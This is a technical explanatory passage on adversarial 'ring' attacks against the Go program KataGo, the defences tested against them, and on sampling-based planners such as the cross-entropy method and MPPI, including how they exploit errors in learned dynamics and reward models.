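KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an attacker took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. It also takes two figures for the December 2023 network from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI.

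| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | None | 100% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
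| December 2023, more such training | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
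| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search consistently helped KataGo, so these results show no sign of lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. But the benefit varied greatly between attackers. Against the separately trained attacker, eight times as much search almost eliminated the losses. Against the original attack, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games (72%) with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. With 50 games per setting, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions in which KataGo missed the right move even after a billion visits.

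Search can correct a wrong value by following a line of play until the capture happens. But if the network rates nearly every continuation as a win, the search is unlikely to examine the few lines that reveal the danger. This would explain why KataGo detected the threat so late, although the experiments do not test this directly.

Additional training reliably defended KataGo against attacks it had already faced. In the nine-round experiment, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, with 256 visits per move. New variants of the attack still succeeded, even though their rings look only slightly different to humans. The December 2023 network also lost 91% of games at 512 visits to an unrelated attack, in which the network needlessly gives away two stones. These percentages are not a ranking of the defences, because a low win rate for the attacker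 may only mean that its training got stuck.

These results also don't clearly show that the value network is misspecified in the strict sense. Training on ring positions corrected the values for familiar rings, which suggests that a lack of relevant data was part of the problem. The vision transformer lost games too, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such positions. It is still unknown whether a network of this kind could learn correct values for every possible ring.

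A more recent defeat, in July 2026, had different causes. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin received a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In that game, the players contested territory without a major fight, so it gives no evidence about the ring weakness.

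### The cross-entropy method and MPPI

Robots usually have a continuous range of actions, so their planners cannot list every possible action as a Go program can. Instead, they sample whole sequences of actions. In model-predictive control, the planner looks for a good sequence over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, observes the new situation and plans again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that new observations let the planner correct its earlier errors.

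The cross-entropy method searches for a sequence in several rounds:

1. It draws action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. It predicts the result of each sequence with the dynamics model and calculates the cost.
3. It keeps the sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites.
4. It fits a new normal distribution to the elites and starts the next round from there.

Model Predictive Path Integral control, or MPPI, uses all the samples instead of a fixed number of elites. It adds random changes to its current sequence to produce candidates $a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(N)}$ with predicted costs $L_1,\dots,L_N$. The new sequence is their weighted average:

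$$\mu=\sum_{n=1}^N w_n\,a^{(n)},\qquad w_n=\frac{e^{-L_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^N e^{-L_m/\tau}}.$$

MPPI weights candidates by the Boltzmann rule at temperature $\tau$, with negative cost as the score. Suppose three candidates start with steering angles of 0.5, 0.3 and −1 and have costs of 1, 1.2 and 3. At a temperature of 0.2, their weights are 73%, 27% and almost zero, so MPPI steers at about 0.45. The cross-entropy method with two elites would centre its next round on 0.40. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) combines the two methods by applying Boltzmann weights only to the elites.

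The Boltzmann rule picks one of the scored options, but MPPI executes a weighted average of them, which it may never have scored. If swerving left and swerving right around a post score equally well, the average can lead straight into the post. *A Lightweight Library* describes MPPI as able to handle several separate good solutions, but this is true of the weights and not necessarily of the weighted average. Replanning reduces the problem, because a small random difference can shift the next average to one side. *WestWorld* (2026) replans with MPPI step by step to control simulated walking robots, using a learned dynamics model.

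### Exploiting errors in a learned model

Both methods favour sequences with a low predicted cost, so they are subject to the optimizer's curse. Some sequences have a low predicted cost only because the model underestimates their true cost. The cross-entropy method then draws its next samples near those sequences.

Repeated rounds can therefore move the search much further from the starting distribution than a single selection does. Suppose each round keeps the best tenth of the sequences and the next distribution matches them exactly. After five rounds, the planner samples from the top 1/100,000 of the original distribution, which is quantilization with $M=100{,}000$. The typical error could then be up to 316 times as large as at the start. Fitting a normal distribution makes this selection less exact, but it can also produce sequences that the original distribution almost never would.

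One response is to draw some candidate action sequences from a learned policy, much as MuZero's policy network guides its search. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) does this for MPPI with learned dynamics and a learned reward. *GEM-MPC* (2026) describes planners that mix such candidates with samples from MPPI's broader distribution. The policy's candidates stay close to actions that already look useful. The broader samples can still find better sequences or errors in the model.

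Planners can also penalise uncertainty. Many train an ensemble of models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. They can stop a simulated sequence when the disagreement becomes too large, or subtract the disagreement from the sequence's score. *K-PWM* (2026) penalises the uncertainty that a learned dynamics model predicts along the sequence. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) instead penalises the learned value at the end of the horizon, using the disagreement among several value networks. The penalty rises more steeply when the disagreement is above its recent average. The paper treats disagreement only as a stand-in for the actual error.

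Such a penalty failed in an experiment in *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026). A simulated robot crossed an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it could only partly observe through 32 distance sensors. The planner drew 50 sequences of ten actions and scored each by its final distance to the goal plus a penalty for risk. The dynamics model was learned, but the distance formula was fixed and correct. The table shows how often the robot collided in 200 trials per setting.

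| Risk penalty | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned predictor of collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest predicted distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Disagreement shows where the robot's movement is hard to predict, which is not necessarily where it might hit something. It ranked a collision state above a safe one only 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the learned collision predictor. According to Wang, the penalty pushed the robot towards predictable routes that sometimes ran close to obstacles. The increase from 26% to 34% is less than two standard errors if the trials are treated as independent, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. Wang limits the conclusion to partly observed settings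 with sudden failures and expects disagreement to work better where movement is smooth and fully visible.

More accurate predictions did not reliably lead to better plans either. An ensemble with an average squared prediction error of 0.90 collided in 38% of trials, while a single model with an error of 1.47 collided in 14%. As with reward models, an average over typical situations can hide the few errors that affect the choice of plan.

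### Learned rewards in these planners

The collision predictor is the closest to a learned reward model in the robot experiments. It learned from the recorded outcomes of earlier trials and stayed fixed while the planner used it. It almost halved the collision rate, which shows that an imperfect learned score can be useful in fixed-model search. However, choosing among 50 sequences is mild optimisation, and the experiment does not show whether a much larger search would find sequences that the predictor wrongly rates as safe.

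The KataGo matches involved far more search and a determined opponent. Unlike most planners with learned rewards, KataGo can reach the end of the game and use the true result if it searches far enough. For this reason, search would probably help most such planners even less than the limited amount it helped KataGo against the ring attack. However, an opponent who steers the game towards KataGo's errors makes those errors affect play more often than they would in ordinary planning.

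The MuZero results cannot separate reward errors from dynamics errors. Deep Sea with AlphaZero combines a learned reward with exact dynamics, but the agent observes true rewards and keeps learning, so its model can become correct. A test of misspecified rewards would need exact dynamics, a reward model that cannot represent the true reward, and the same search run with and without true feedback. Text and simple simulated games would both suit this test because their dynamics are known and the experimenter can choose the true reward.
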